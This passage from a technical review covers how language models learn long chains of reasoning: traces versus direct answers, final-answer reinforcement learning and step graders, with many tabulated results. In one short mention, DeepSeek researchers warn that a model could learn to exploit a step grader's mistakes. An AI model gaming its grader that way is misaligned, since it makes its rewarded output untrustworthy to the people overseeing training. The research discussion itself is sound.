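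| Method | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole proof at once | 93.4% | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| one inference at a time | 90.4% | 88.9% | 87.8% |

The whole-proof model reached 89.3% at K = 5 when its training included proofs of that depth, so it could write them but had not learned to do so from shorter ones. It also wrote the answer before the proof, so the proof could not help it find the answer. The other model read each conclusion before making the next inference, but an outside program ran the loop. This model had to derive every possible consequence before looking for the one in the question, and each new fact took up part of its limited input.

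The comparison may slightly overstate how far one-step training extrapolates. Some sets of facts and rules in the K = 3 data had consequences up to seven steps deep, though the questions did not cover them. The one-step model trained on sequences of these consequences, so it may have practised inferences from chains longer than three steps.

### PITA: four families of logical statements

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compared written traces with direct answers on a much larger scale. Its dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements that combine variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). A statement counts as true if it holds for every combination of true and false values of its variables. Each statement comes with a record of a proof search in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

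To prove p → (q ∨ p), the search assumes p and then has to prove q ∨ p. It tries the left side, q, gets stuck and backtracks. It then tries the right side, p, which it has already assumed, and ends with "success". The trace includes the failed attempt at q. For a false statement, the search has to try every option before it ends with "failure".

Tong and colleagues define a problem's depth as the number of distinct states in this search, including those in dead ends. This measures how much the trace model has to write. The shortest proof may be much shorter, and a model that answers directly may not need a proof. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring variable names and the order of items joined by "and" or "or".

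They built four families of statements:

- **Full**: every statement with up to five variables or constants, using all three connectives;
- **Imply**: every statement with up to seven, using only "implies";
- **Or**: statements of the form p → (q₁ ∨ q₂ ∨ …), which are true if p appears in the list;
- **Pigeonhole**: statements about whether pigeons that can each use only certain holes must end up sharing one.

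| Family | Shape | Statements | Average tokens, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | broad, shallow | 3.6 million | about 390 |
| Imply | broad, shallow | 11 million | about 1,050 |
| Or | narrowest | 8.7 million | about 9,000 |
| Pigeonhole | narrow, deepest | 51,000 | about 20,000 |

Each average is the family's total tokens divided by its number of statements. The Or family is large but narrow because most of its statements differ only in variable names or order.

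The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on about 80,000 examples per run. One version of each model learned to write the full trace before answering, and the other learned to answer immediately. They trained the models only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the family's median, then tested them on those with longer proofs. Both versions did well on new statements with proofs in the trained length range, so the main difficulty was length.

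### Where traces won and where they lost

Written traces did better on the two broad families, and direct answers did better on the two narrow ones. On pigeonhole problems, the direct models with 7 billion parameters were ahead by up to 50 points. The pattern also held for Gemma and Llama. These are the average results for the largest Qwen models, which had 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion for pigeonhole problems:

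| Family | Direct | Trace | Direct, balanced | Trace, balanced | Traces without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% | 2.3% |
| Imply | 34.8% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% | 1.9% |
| Or | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 96.2–97.1% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% | 49.4% |

The balanced scores weight true and false statements equally. The trace models' balanced scores are ranges because the saved results do not show which unanswered statements were true.

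Balancing matters because searches for false statements tend to be longer. In the Imply family, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the longer test statements were, so a model that had learned to answer "true" by default would get most of the longer ones wrong. Balancing cuts the trace model's lead on this family from 42 points to between 7 and 11, so most of the lead came from how much better it handled the change in the proportion of true answers. On pigeonhole problems, always answering "false" would have scored 86.8%, more than the direct model did. But the direct model could distinguish true statements from false ones, since it got all of the true ones and 80.9% of the false ones right.

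The Or family also shows that a longer proof does not always require a longer chain of steps. A model that writes a trace has to work through the nested brackets one level at a time, but a direct model only has to check whether p appears in the list, which a transformer can do in parallel. The direct model's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can generalise to longer chains.

Pigeonhole problems may also have a shortcut that lets a model answer without searching. Tong and colleagues chose 36 sets of conditions and wrote each with every arrangement of brackets, which gives about 1,400 versions per set. The brackets can change the length of the search but not the answer. If versions of the same set fell on both sides of the length limit, a direct model could have learned the answer from the shorter versions and recognised the longer ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

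### Traces that never finish

The trace models' largest failure was not reaching an answer, which happened in 49.4% of the tests on pigeonhole problems. The researchers stopped each attempt at 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had no answer. Since the average pigeonhole example takes about 20,000 tokens, and the test used the longer half, the models had little room for extra steps.

In one example, the model followed the correct search for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. Its search then diverged and never finished, although the correct trace would have fitted within the limit. This is a form of compounding error in which one bookkeeping mistake can keep the search from ending.

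The trace model would probably still have done worse than the direct model on pigeonhole problems if it had finished every trace. Among the traces it did finish, about 72% gave the right answer, compared with 83.4% for the direct model.

Some traces did extend correctly to much longer problems. On one Or problem, the model wrote several thousand tokens without a mistake, far more than any training example contained. On a Full problem, it reproduced a search of depth 7 after training on depths of up to 4. These are individual successes, but they are clearer evidence of generalisation to longer chains than the direct models' scores, because the models writing traces had to write out every extra step.

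### Right answers after invalid traces

A trace model can give a correct answer with an incorrect trace. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check traces from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model per family, on 100 longer problems each. They counted a trace as valid if Lean accepted every step and every state matched the one the model had written.

| Family | Right answers | Right answers with a valid trace |
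|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 72 |
| Imply | 59 | 23 |
| Or | 95 | 86 |
| Pigeonhole | 48 | 30 |

More than half of the right answers on Imply problems followed an invalid trace. When the model declared a statement true, its proof was valid in all 32 cases for the Or family and 19 of 29 for Full, but in only one of 37 for Imply and none of 15 for pigeonhole problems. A correct answer of "failure" is also weaker evidence, because Lean can check the individual steps but not whether the search tried everything.

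Answer accuracy is an unreliable score on longer chains, even for models that write out their reasoning, because with two possible answers a model can make a mistake partway through and still end up right. All 52 valid proofs led to the right answer, so following the steps correctly was useful.

The trace models may also have done better because they received more training, since a proof contains many more target tokens than a single answer. To test this, the researchers took models that had already trained on traces and continued each in two ways. One copy learned to answer directly, and the other kept learning traces until it had trained on about as many additional tokens. Traces still scored higher on the broad families, with medians of 82% against 69% on Full and 57% against 30% on Imply. Direct answers still scored higher on Or, by 100% to 96.5%, and on pigeonhole problems, by 48% to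 2%, though the pigeonhole models had only 500 million parameters and varied widely between runs. The results suggest that a model benefits from writing the steps at test time, not just from having seen them in training.

### A simpler task with the same reversal

Tong and colleagues looked for an explanation in transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A leads to C from the facts that A leads to B and B leads to C. Their version has B separate branches, each a line of D symbols:

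a₁ → a₂ → a₃ → … → a_D

The network receives two symbols and has to say whether the first leads to the second. Training covers linked pairs up to a certain distance apart, and testing uses pairs further apart. The number of branches sets the breadth, and their length sets the depth. A single-layer transformer either answers immediately or first lists all the other symbols on the second symbol's branch. For the pair a₂ and a₉, the trace version reads:

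a₂, a₉, a₁, a₂, a₃, …, a₈, a₁₀, …, a_D, answer

Since a₂ appears twice, it must be on that branch.

The direct network's accuracy on distant pairs falls roughly as 1/B², where B is the number of branches, so doubling B cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The drop involves hidden units that push the answer towards "not linked". Training keeps these units inactive for nearby pairs on the same branch but includes no distant pairs, so the units can become active for a distant pair and make the network reject a correct link. With more branches, each symbol appears in more unlinked pairs, which strengthens this push.

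The trace network avoids the problem because it has no position encoding and ignores the order of its earlier inputs. Suppose training covered distances up to two. In the test example above, a₂ and a₉ are seven steps apart, but a₃ is also in the list. Swapping a₉ and a₃ gives a training example about a₂ and a₃ with the same symbols. If the network gets every training example right, it must also get the test example right.

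Longer branches cause a different problem. The trained network pays nearly equal attention to all its inputs, so it effectively averages their vectors. Each symbol's vector has H random entries, where H is the width of the network. If the input contains L symbols, the entries of the average have these variances:

no repeated symbol: 1/L

one repeated symbol: (L + 2)/L²

A repeated symbol therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/L, an increase of 20% for L = 10 but only 2% for L = 100. A wider network has more entries from which to detect the difference. Tong and colleagues prove that, if the vectors are newly drawn for every example, the network's advantage over guessing is at most on the order of √H / L, so doubling the width lets the trace network handle branches only about 1.4 times as long. The direct network reads two symbols however long the branch is, and doubling its width lets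 it handle branches about twice as long.

The model reproduces the reversal, but through a different mechanism from the one behind the main failure on PITA. The analysis assumes the network has already written a correct list, so it leaves out compounding error and unfinished traces. Tong and colleagues present the model as evidence that the pattern is not unique to PITA, rather than as an explanation of how the language models failed.

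It is also a weak test of longer chains. The trace always lists the entire branch, so a distant pair does not need a longer trace than a nearby one. Every unlinked pair also comes from two different branches, so the network only has to decide whether the symbols share a branch, without following the links in order. When the researchers let the trace stop once it reached the first symbol, the network generalised much worse.

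### Fixed searches, reinforcement learning and the choice of examples

Every trace in PITA comes from the same search procedure, which tries the options in a fixed order and writes down each dead end. Training on these traces does not reward shorter proofs. This limits what the pigeonhole result shows, since a trace with fewer dead ends might have finished. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) trained models on traces from A\*, which explores promising options first, and then used reinforcement learning. Its models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, matched or outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on proofs in ordinary language.

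Reinforcement learning alone may not solve the length problem. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applied GRPO to models that had already learned to write traces for problems like those of Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve on problems outside the training distribution. A second method, FlowRL, made the models miss more inferences as depth increased.

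The benefit of training on correct proofs may depend on the kind of generalisation. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared it with reinforcement learning on logic problems, using the same budget for both. Training on correct proofs gave 97.3% on new problems of the same kind, and reinforcement learning gave 90.3%. But only reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the average across eight other reasoning benchmarks. Neither score measures performance on proofs longer than those in training.

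The mix of proof lengths in training also matters. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) reports that models trained only on deep proofs too often classified statements as impossible to derive. Adding short proofs prevented this in three model families. PITA's training sets included short proofs, but the length limit changed the balance of true and false statements, so its results combine the effects of longer traces and this changed balance.

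The four families differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and number of tokens, as well as in depth and breadth. A cleaner test would use one family of problems with many possible answers and no shortcut, and lengthen only the chain.

### How learning with traces develops over time

Written traces also change how quickly a model learns. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The networks learned individual facts about all of them, but practised combining facts for only 90%. The researchers then tested them on combinations involving the other 10%, after up to 200,000 training steps:

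| Task | Answer only | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| find the largest or smallest of 3 values | 91% | 96% |
| sort 3 entities | 18% | 92% |
| sort 4 entities | 4% | 83% |
| follow a chain of 2 relations | 0% | 100% |
| find the one entity that meets 2 conditions | 0% | 1% |

The sorting scores give partial credit for entities in the right position. The two networks differed most on chains of relations, where the trace network generalised within 3,000 steps and the answer-only network never did. Training and testing used the same number of facts per question, so the study tests new combinations of familiar facts rather than longer chains.

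The failure with two conditions shows that a trace does not help if its last step remains too hard. The network had to list the entities that met each condition and then find the one on both lists. With the simplest trace format, it wrote the lists correctly but almost never found the shared entity. Having it count how often each entity appeared did not help.

Pengmei and colleagues described each learning curve with an equation that depends on the number of training steps, t:

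accuracy(t) = A / (1 + exp(−s · (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

A is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, s controls how steeply it rises, and t₀ is the step at which accuracy reaches half of A. For sorting with traces, the fitted values were:

| Entities to sort | t₀, least training data | t₀, most training data | A, most training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86,000 | 55,000 | 91% |
| 4 | 148,000 | 85,000 | 86% |
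| 5 | 200,000 | 118,000 | 80% |

The network learned earlier with more examples and later with longer lists. With five entities and the least data, it reached the halfway point only when training ended, so the rest of that curve is an extrapolation. The equation summarises the timing well but does not explain why traces speed up learning.

Tests of the networks' hidden states give a partial explanation. On the comparison task, the answer-only network built up the answer gradually over its layers. Writing the values first made the trace network's final step easier, and the researchers could then read the answer from its hidden states at every layer.

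For a period during training, the networks also often gave the right answer after a wrong trace. On comparison and sorting, this gap between answer and trace accuracy opened as the networks began to generalise and closed later. It was larger and lasted longer on harder problems. The invalid traces in PITA could partly reflect the same stage of learning, since Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their models for only about 2,500 steps. However, they found that further training did not usually improve accuracy. Their check also used proofs longer than those in training, whereas Pengmei and colleagues saw the gap close only at lengths the networks had practised.

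## Rewarding the final answer or grading each step

A model that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake partway through and still give the right answer, as happened in many of the proofs in PITA. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer treats such an attempt as a complete success. It has still become a standard way to train language models to reason, because it needs no labelled steps. In several experiments it helped models solve longer chains than they had practised. In others it did not help, usually because the model never produced a right answer to reward. Grading each step avoids some of these problems, but researchers have tested it mainly on harder mathematics problems, which are not always longer.

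### How a final-answer reward changes a model

Most of these studies use GRPO, which samples several attempts at each question and strengthens the better ones, as in *Beyond Memorization*. A program gives each attempt a reward R, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method turns it into a score:

score = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

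Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with positive scores and lowers it in attempts with negative scores. If one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share its score, so a wrong step inside a right attempt becomes more likely too.

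When a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 training steps, it got every attempt right on more than half of them. That share later settled at about 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems that still gave a useful training signal.

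Long chains cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and makes eight attempts per question. At K = 2, about 90% of these groups of eight contain at least one right answer, compared with 22% at K = 5 and less than 1% at K = 10.

The usual comparison is with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the right attempts and trains the model to imitate them with ordinary next-token prediction. It also requires the model to succeed sometimes, but it discards the wrong attempts, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them.

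### Nested string functions

The best-known evidence that final-answer rewards can extend chains comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_20 turns kqz into k-q-z, and func_11 turns k-q-z into -q-zk, apparently by moving the first character to the end. Nesting them gives a chain with K = 2:

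func_11(func_20(kqz)) = func_11(k-q-z) = -q-zk

If func_11 always moves the first character, applying it once more gives q-zk-, with K = 3. The order matters, because applying func_11 first would give q-z-k.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they showed it the functions' definitions, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the second, it saw only the names. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained the model on one and tested it on the other.

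| Second-stage training | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning, K = 1 | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| reinforcement learning, K = 2 | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| rejection fine-tuning, K = 2 | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

The model had practised nesting only two functions, but its accuracy on longer chains rose from 5% to nearly 30% at K = 3 and from 1% to 15% at K = 4, and it also improved at K = 5. Practising single functions produced almost no improvement on chains, so the reward had to come from problems that required nesting.

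The gains still fade quickly as K increases. If errors are independent, 64% accuracy at K = 2 implies about 80% per function, which would give 51% at K = 3 and 41% at K = 4. The actual results were well below these figures. The model evidently learned something about nesting functions, but not a procedure that worked equally well at every length.

The contrast with rejection fine-tuning is weaker evidence about generalising to longer chains than it looks. That model got only 15% right at K = 2, so it had barely learned the chains it practised, and we would expect it to fail at K = 3.

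*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison with the same kind of function. In one experiment, a model given supervised training on correct written answers solved 83% of familiar three-function combinations but only 22% of new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%.

They also ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on a model that had imitated chains of three functions, then tested it on chains of four (K = 4). Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 14.8% when the rewarded problems used single functions, and to 42.6% when they used chains of three. Reinforcement learning on three-function chains kept an advantage in tests up to K = 8.

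### When there is no success to reward

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone could not teach a model to combine steps it already knew. They used arithmetic in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Some problems had linked parts, with the answer to one part appearing in the next. When the supervised examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, performance did not improve, although the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string-function results.

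Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, looked for the point where learning becomes possible. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 58213 gives 82135, and then applying G gives 12135. Each problem used two to four operations, including both F and G.

All the models in this comparison could carry out each operation almost perfectly. Qu gave them different numbers of worked examples that combined the operations, then used the same reinforcement learning on all of them. Each cell shows accuracy on new problems before and after it:

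| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Gemma improved even though it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning. Qu found that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and these few successes were apparently enough. The training and test problems had the same range of lengths, so these results show what it takes to learn a chain, but not whether the model can extend one beyond the lengths it trained on.

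A supervised warm-up can provide the missing successes without new human labels. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a small transformer on one- and two-function chains from the string task. They then had it solve longer chains one function at a time, feeding each output into the next function, and used the results as training examples for the whole chain.

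On chains of five functions, direct reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer, even with twice the compute. After a warm-up, accuracy rose steadily, although only 77% of the warm-up labels were correct. On a programming task where the model already succeeded sometimes, the warm-up mainly saved compute. Accuracy reached 55.6% with the warm-up and half the compute, compared with 54.3% for direct reinforcement learning with the full amount.

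The result least favourable to reinforcement learning comes from Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models had to find a program that turned one coloured grid into another. The researchers removed two-step programs that a single operation could replace, such as two mirror flips that together make a half-turn. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing when the supervised examples contained only one-step programs. When they included two-step programs, it raised the share of two-step tasks solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 points, but did not improve results on three- or four-step tasks. Adding 250 supervised three-step examples raised the three-step score from 1.0% to 9.2%.

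### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the starting model succeeds on the training problems. Kong and colleagues describe the condition for learning a useful move, such as passing one function's output to the next. Let p be the share of attempts that contain the move. Let r₁ be the success rate of attempts with it, and r₀ the success rate of attempts without it. Among the rewarded attempts, the move's share is higher than p by:

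p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / [p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₀]

If 10% of attempts contain the move, and those attempts succeed 50% of the time while the rest succeed 5% of the time, then about 53% of the rewarded attempts contain the move. Training on these rewards makes the move more common. But if the model's probability of making the move is zero, training does not raise it, however useful the move would have been. If the probability is tiny, a training run may never sample the move.

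This explains most of the string-function dispute. Yuan and colleagues' model solved about 5% of three-function problems before they rewarded it for two-function ones, so it must have received some rewards from the start. Shin and colleagues' small transformer received no rewards on chains of five. *OMEGA (2025)* reports a different failure. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills brought large gains, but these did not reliably carry over to problems that combined the skills. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training.

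The data a model trains on before reinforcement learning also matters, even if it includes no solved problems of the target kind. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, using some rules that shortened a string and others that lengthened it. The model later learned efficient ways to shorten strings through reinforcement learning only if the earlier data often had several shortening steps in a row. Data with about as many shortening steps, but fewer in a row, did not work. Large pretrained models have probably trained on a lot of code with nested functions, which may have given Llama a similar advantage.

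The choice of score accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. If a model finds a solution once in 10 attempts, making it succeed every time greatly improves its single-attempt accuracy but hardly changes its score over 64 attempts. Ma and Anand used the score over 64 attempts, and the benefit of reinforcement learning disappeared at 256 attempts. Their models also had to discover which operations to use, whereas in the string task the functions are given in order.

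### Beyond the rewarded length

A success rate above zero lets a model learn from its training problems, but does not ensure that it will solve longer ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, whose supervised examples had two to five arithmetic steps. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the steps in reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on either short or long problems and tested every model on problems with six to nine steps:

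| Method in the supervised examples | Test problems | Before | After rewards on 2–5 steps | After rewards on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forwards only | find the result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| backwards only | find the start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| both | all | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Rewards on short problems made the single-method models worse on long ones. The model that could use both methods improved, but mainly because it learned which method suited each problem. Only rewards on long problems made the backward method reliable at that length.

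These models could already solve the short problems almost every time with their preferred method, so most groups of attempts probably had identical rewards. In the string-function task, however, the model had not yet mastered a skill that the two-function problems required. Short problems seem to help with longer ones when they teach the model how to link steps, but much less when the model can already link them and only needs to stay accurate for longer.

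He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that practice on sequences of operations can help a model carry out longer ones. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for carrying out 5 to 10 operations on data structures such as lists and search trees, then tested it on up to 30. It did better than the original model and a model rewarded for single operations, though accuracy fell as sequences grew longer. The single-operation model gained little on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. On a harder task that combined results from separate branches, its accuracy soon fell almost to zero, although it handled the individual operations nearly perfectly.

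In the same study, supervised training on correct written steps worked well at the practised lengths, but performance dropped sharply on longer sequences. It dropped less with reinforcement learning. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two objectives on longer chains. However, the length setting can also make the data structure larger, which may make each step harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chain length.

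In Countdown, as in the polynomial task, a problem can contain more operations without a longer chain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve Countdown problems with more numbers than in training. But the models learned balanced expressions such as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), with K = 2, before chain-like ones such as ((a + b) × c) − d, with K = 3. Some of the gains on larger problems may therefore come from expressions with short chains.

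### Linked mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues found that training on two linked problems in ordinary mathematics also helped with three. They linked problems by making a number in one depend on the answer to another. For example, the first problem asks for X, the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. Those values are 2 and 5, so X = 7. The next problem uses the number Y = X − 6, so the model has to find X before it can work out that Y = 1.

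They rewarded only the answer to the last problem, then tested the models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on chains with more links than the training problems had. But each link is a mathematics problem with several steps of its own, so a chain of three easy problems may need less reasoning than a chain of two hard ones. The models' earlier training also included many mathematical solutions, some of which may have contained longer chains.

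The benefit depended on the link between the problems. Training with two unrelated problems in one prompt gave worse results on standard benchmarks than training on single problems. Giving the model the first answer also removed the benefit. Only 0.43% of the attempts analysed reached the right final answer with the wrong intermediate value. A final-answer reward can therefore check an intermediate step indirectly, if the model can rarely get the answer without that step.

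### Solving longer problems by shortening them

Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-rewriting task shows why success on a longer problem may not mean that a model applied the rule more times. The model had to reduce a string to a single letter, with a limit of 256 tokens for its written steps. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, the string bae takes two steps:

bae → bc → a

The researchers defined difficulty by how far the shortest solution with ordinary steps exceeded the limit. Level 1 problems could be solved within the limit, level 2 problems needed one step more than it allowed, and so on. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but afterwards it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

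The model did so by learning to write bae → a directly and by carrying out independent steps at the same time. The problems required more applications of the original rules than any in training, too many for the model to write out within the limit. Instead, it learned valid shortcuts and used them repeatedly. This is useful generalisation to harder problems, but it differs from repeating a fixed step more often.

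Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first, then stopped improving, and its attempts contained many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods treat mistakes. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, and an invalid step appears in two of the right attempts and all four wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the two right attempts that contain the step, including the step itself. GRPO compares right attempts with wrong ones, and because the step is more common in the wrong ones, it makes the step less likely overall. The final-answer reward discouraged invalid steps without grading them, but only because they were more common in wrong attempts.

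### Grading each step

A step grader, or process reward model, estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. If rₜ is its estimate for step t, the training loss for that step is −log rₜ when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − rₜ) when the label is "incorrect". Researchers use the estimates to choose among finished solutions or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first large comparison of the two methods in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. They used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of right answers whose written solution contains at least one wrong step.

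| Training | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| imitation of written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

On these short problems, the two methods gave almost the same number of right answers, but the model trained on final answers reached far more of them through faulty reasoning. In the best results, adding learned graders lowered the share of wrong answers to 12.7% and the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning to 3.4%. A grader trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right also learned to recognise many wrong steps.

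Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that grading each step improved final answers too. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems, and trained a grader on them. The grader scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the grader chose the one with the highest score. The chosen answer was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

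The study used the step grader to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. It also did not separate problems by chain length. On 224 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, the step grader again did best, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the final-answer grader. This shows that the step grader could handle new questions, but not whether it could handle longer solutions.

### Training graders on easier problems

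Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so a grader might remain useful on problems too hard for its human teachers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using the MATH benchmark, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. They trained both the solution-writing models and the graders on levels 1 to 3, then applied the graders to levels 4 and 5.

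The graders generalized to the harder problems better than the solution-writing models did. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against a grader scored 34.0% on a 500-problem test covering all levels. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when a grader chose among 1,024 solutions. Neither used human solutions or labels for the hard levels. Models have since far surpassed these scores, but the experiment is still good evidence that step grading can transfer from easier problems to harder ones.

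But harder problems do not necessarily have longer solutions. Adding 100 single-digit numbers takes many steps, all of them easy. A competition problem may need one unusual idea followed by three lines of algebra. The path-star graph is an extreme case, because choosing the first node is hard and writing the rest of the path is easy. A grader that succeeds on level 5 problems may have learned to judge unfamiliar ideas without ever being given a longer solution.

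### Step graders on long solutions

In principle, a step grader that has learned to check single steps should handle long chains well when one rule repeats. Checking a step on the five-cell ring requires only the previous state, the next state and the rule, so step 50 is no harder to check than step 2.

Small grading errors still compound over many steps, as errors do when a model writes the steps. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would pass only 37% of correct 100-step solutions. Multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct also gives longer solutions lower scores. With an estimate of 0.98 per step, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a fifty-step solution scores 0.36. This matters most when the scores are used to choose between short and long solutions to the same problem.

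Another weakness of automatic labels is that they can be wrong. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often sample several continuations from a step and mark it as correct if at least one reaches the right answer. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time and has 99 steps left after a correct first step. Each continuation then succeeds only about 5% of the time. If researchers sample eight, all of them fail about 67% of the time, so the correct first step would usually be marked incorrect. A bad step can also be marked correct, because a continuation can recover from it or reach the answer by luck. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that graders trained on such labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge.

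Graders have also shown weaknesses on difficult or long solutions. *ProcessBench* (2024) asked them to find the first error in solutions to problems that included many from competitions, and existing step graders generally did poorly beyond the easier benchmarks. *DeltaBench* (2025) used the long written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The best model tested scored only 40.8% on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Newer models probably do better, and long reasoning also includes abandoned attempts and corrections, which are harder to judge than steps in a fixed procedure.

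DeepSeek decided against using step graders in the main training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and they warned that a model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. They still considered step graders useful for choosing among finished solutions.

These objections are weaker for a repeated rule, since a program can define and check every step exactly. But exact checks do not help if the reward is all or nothing. Qu's program checked every intermediate value but rewarded an attempt only if the entire solution was right, so the two Qwen models without combined examples received no useful signal. Rewarding each correct step could have provided one, which Qu suggests but did not test.

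None of these grading studies trained a grader on chains up to a known length and then used it on longer ones. A simple experiment would be to train graders on chains of up to five nested string functions, apply them to chains of ten, and compare the models trained with those graders to one rewarded only for final answers.

Graded steps are also useful apart from accuracy, because people can inspect them. A teacher can see where a student's solution goes wrong, and an engineer can find the operation that corrupted a long calculation. Rewarding final answers does not directly train a model to write correct or readable steps. Grading each step does, but a correct written step does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

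## What has been proved about step labels and chain length

Experiments on step labels usually change several things at once, such as the number of training targets and the amount of computation. Proofs can separate these effects, but only for simple tasks and networks. They show that step labels can make a chain of a given length much easier to learn. Only two of the main results cover chains longer than those in training, and both depend on narrow assumptions.

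Much of this theory uses parity, which is 1 if a string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. Each is the exclusive-or of the previous running parity and the current bit. A learner trained on all the running parities only has to learn this two-input rule, while one trained on just the last has to learn the whole calculation from a single-bit label per example.

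### Why the final parity gives almost no signal

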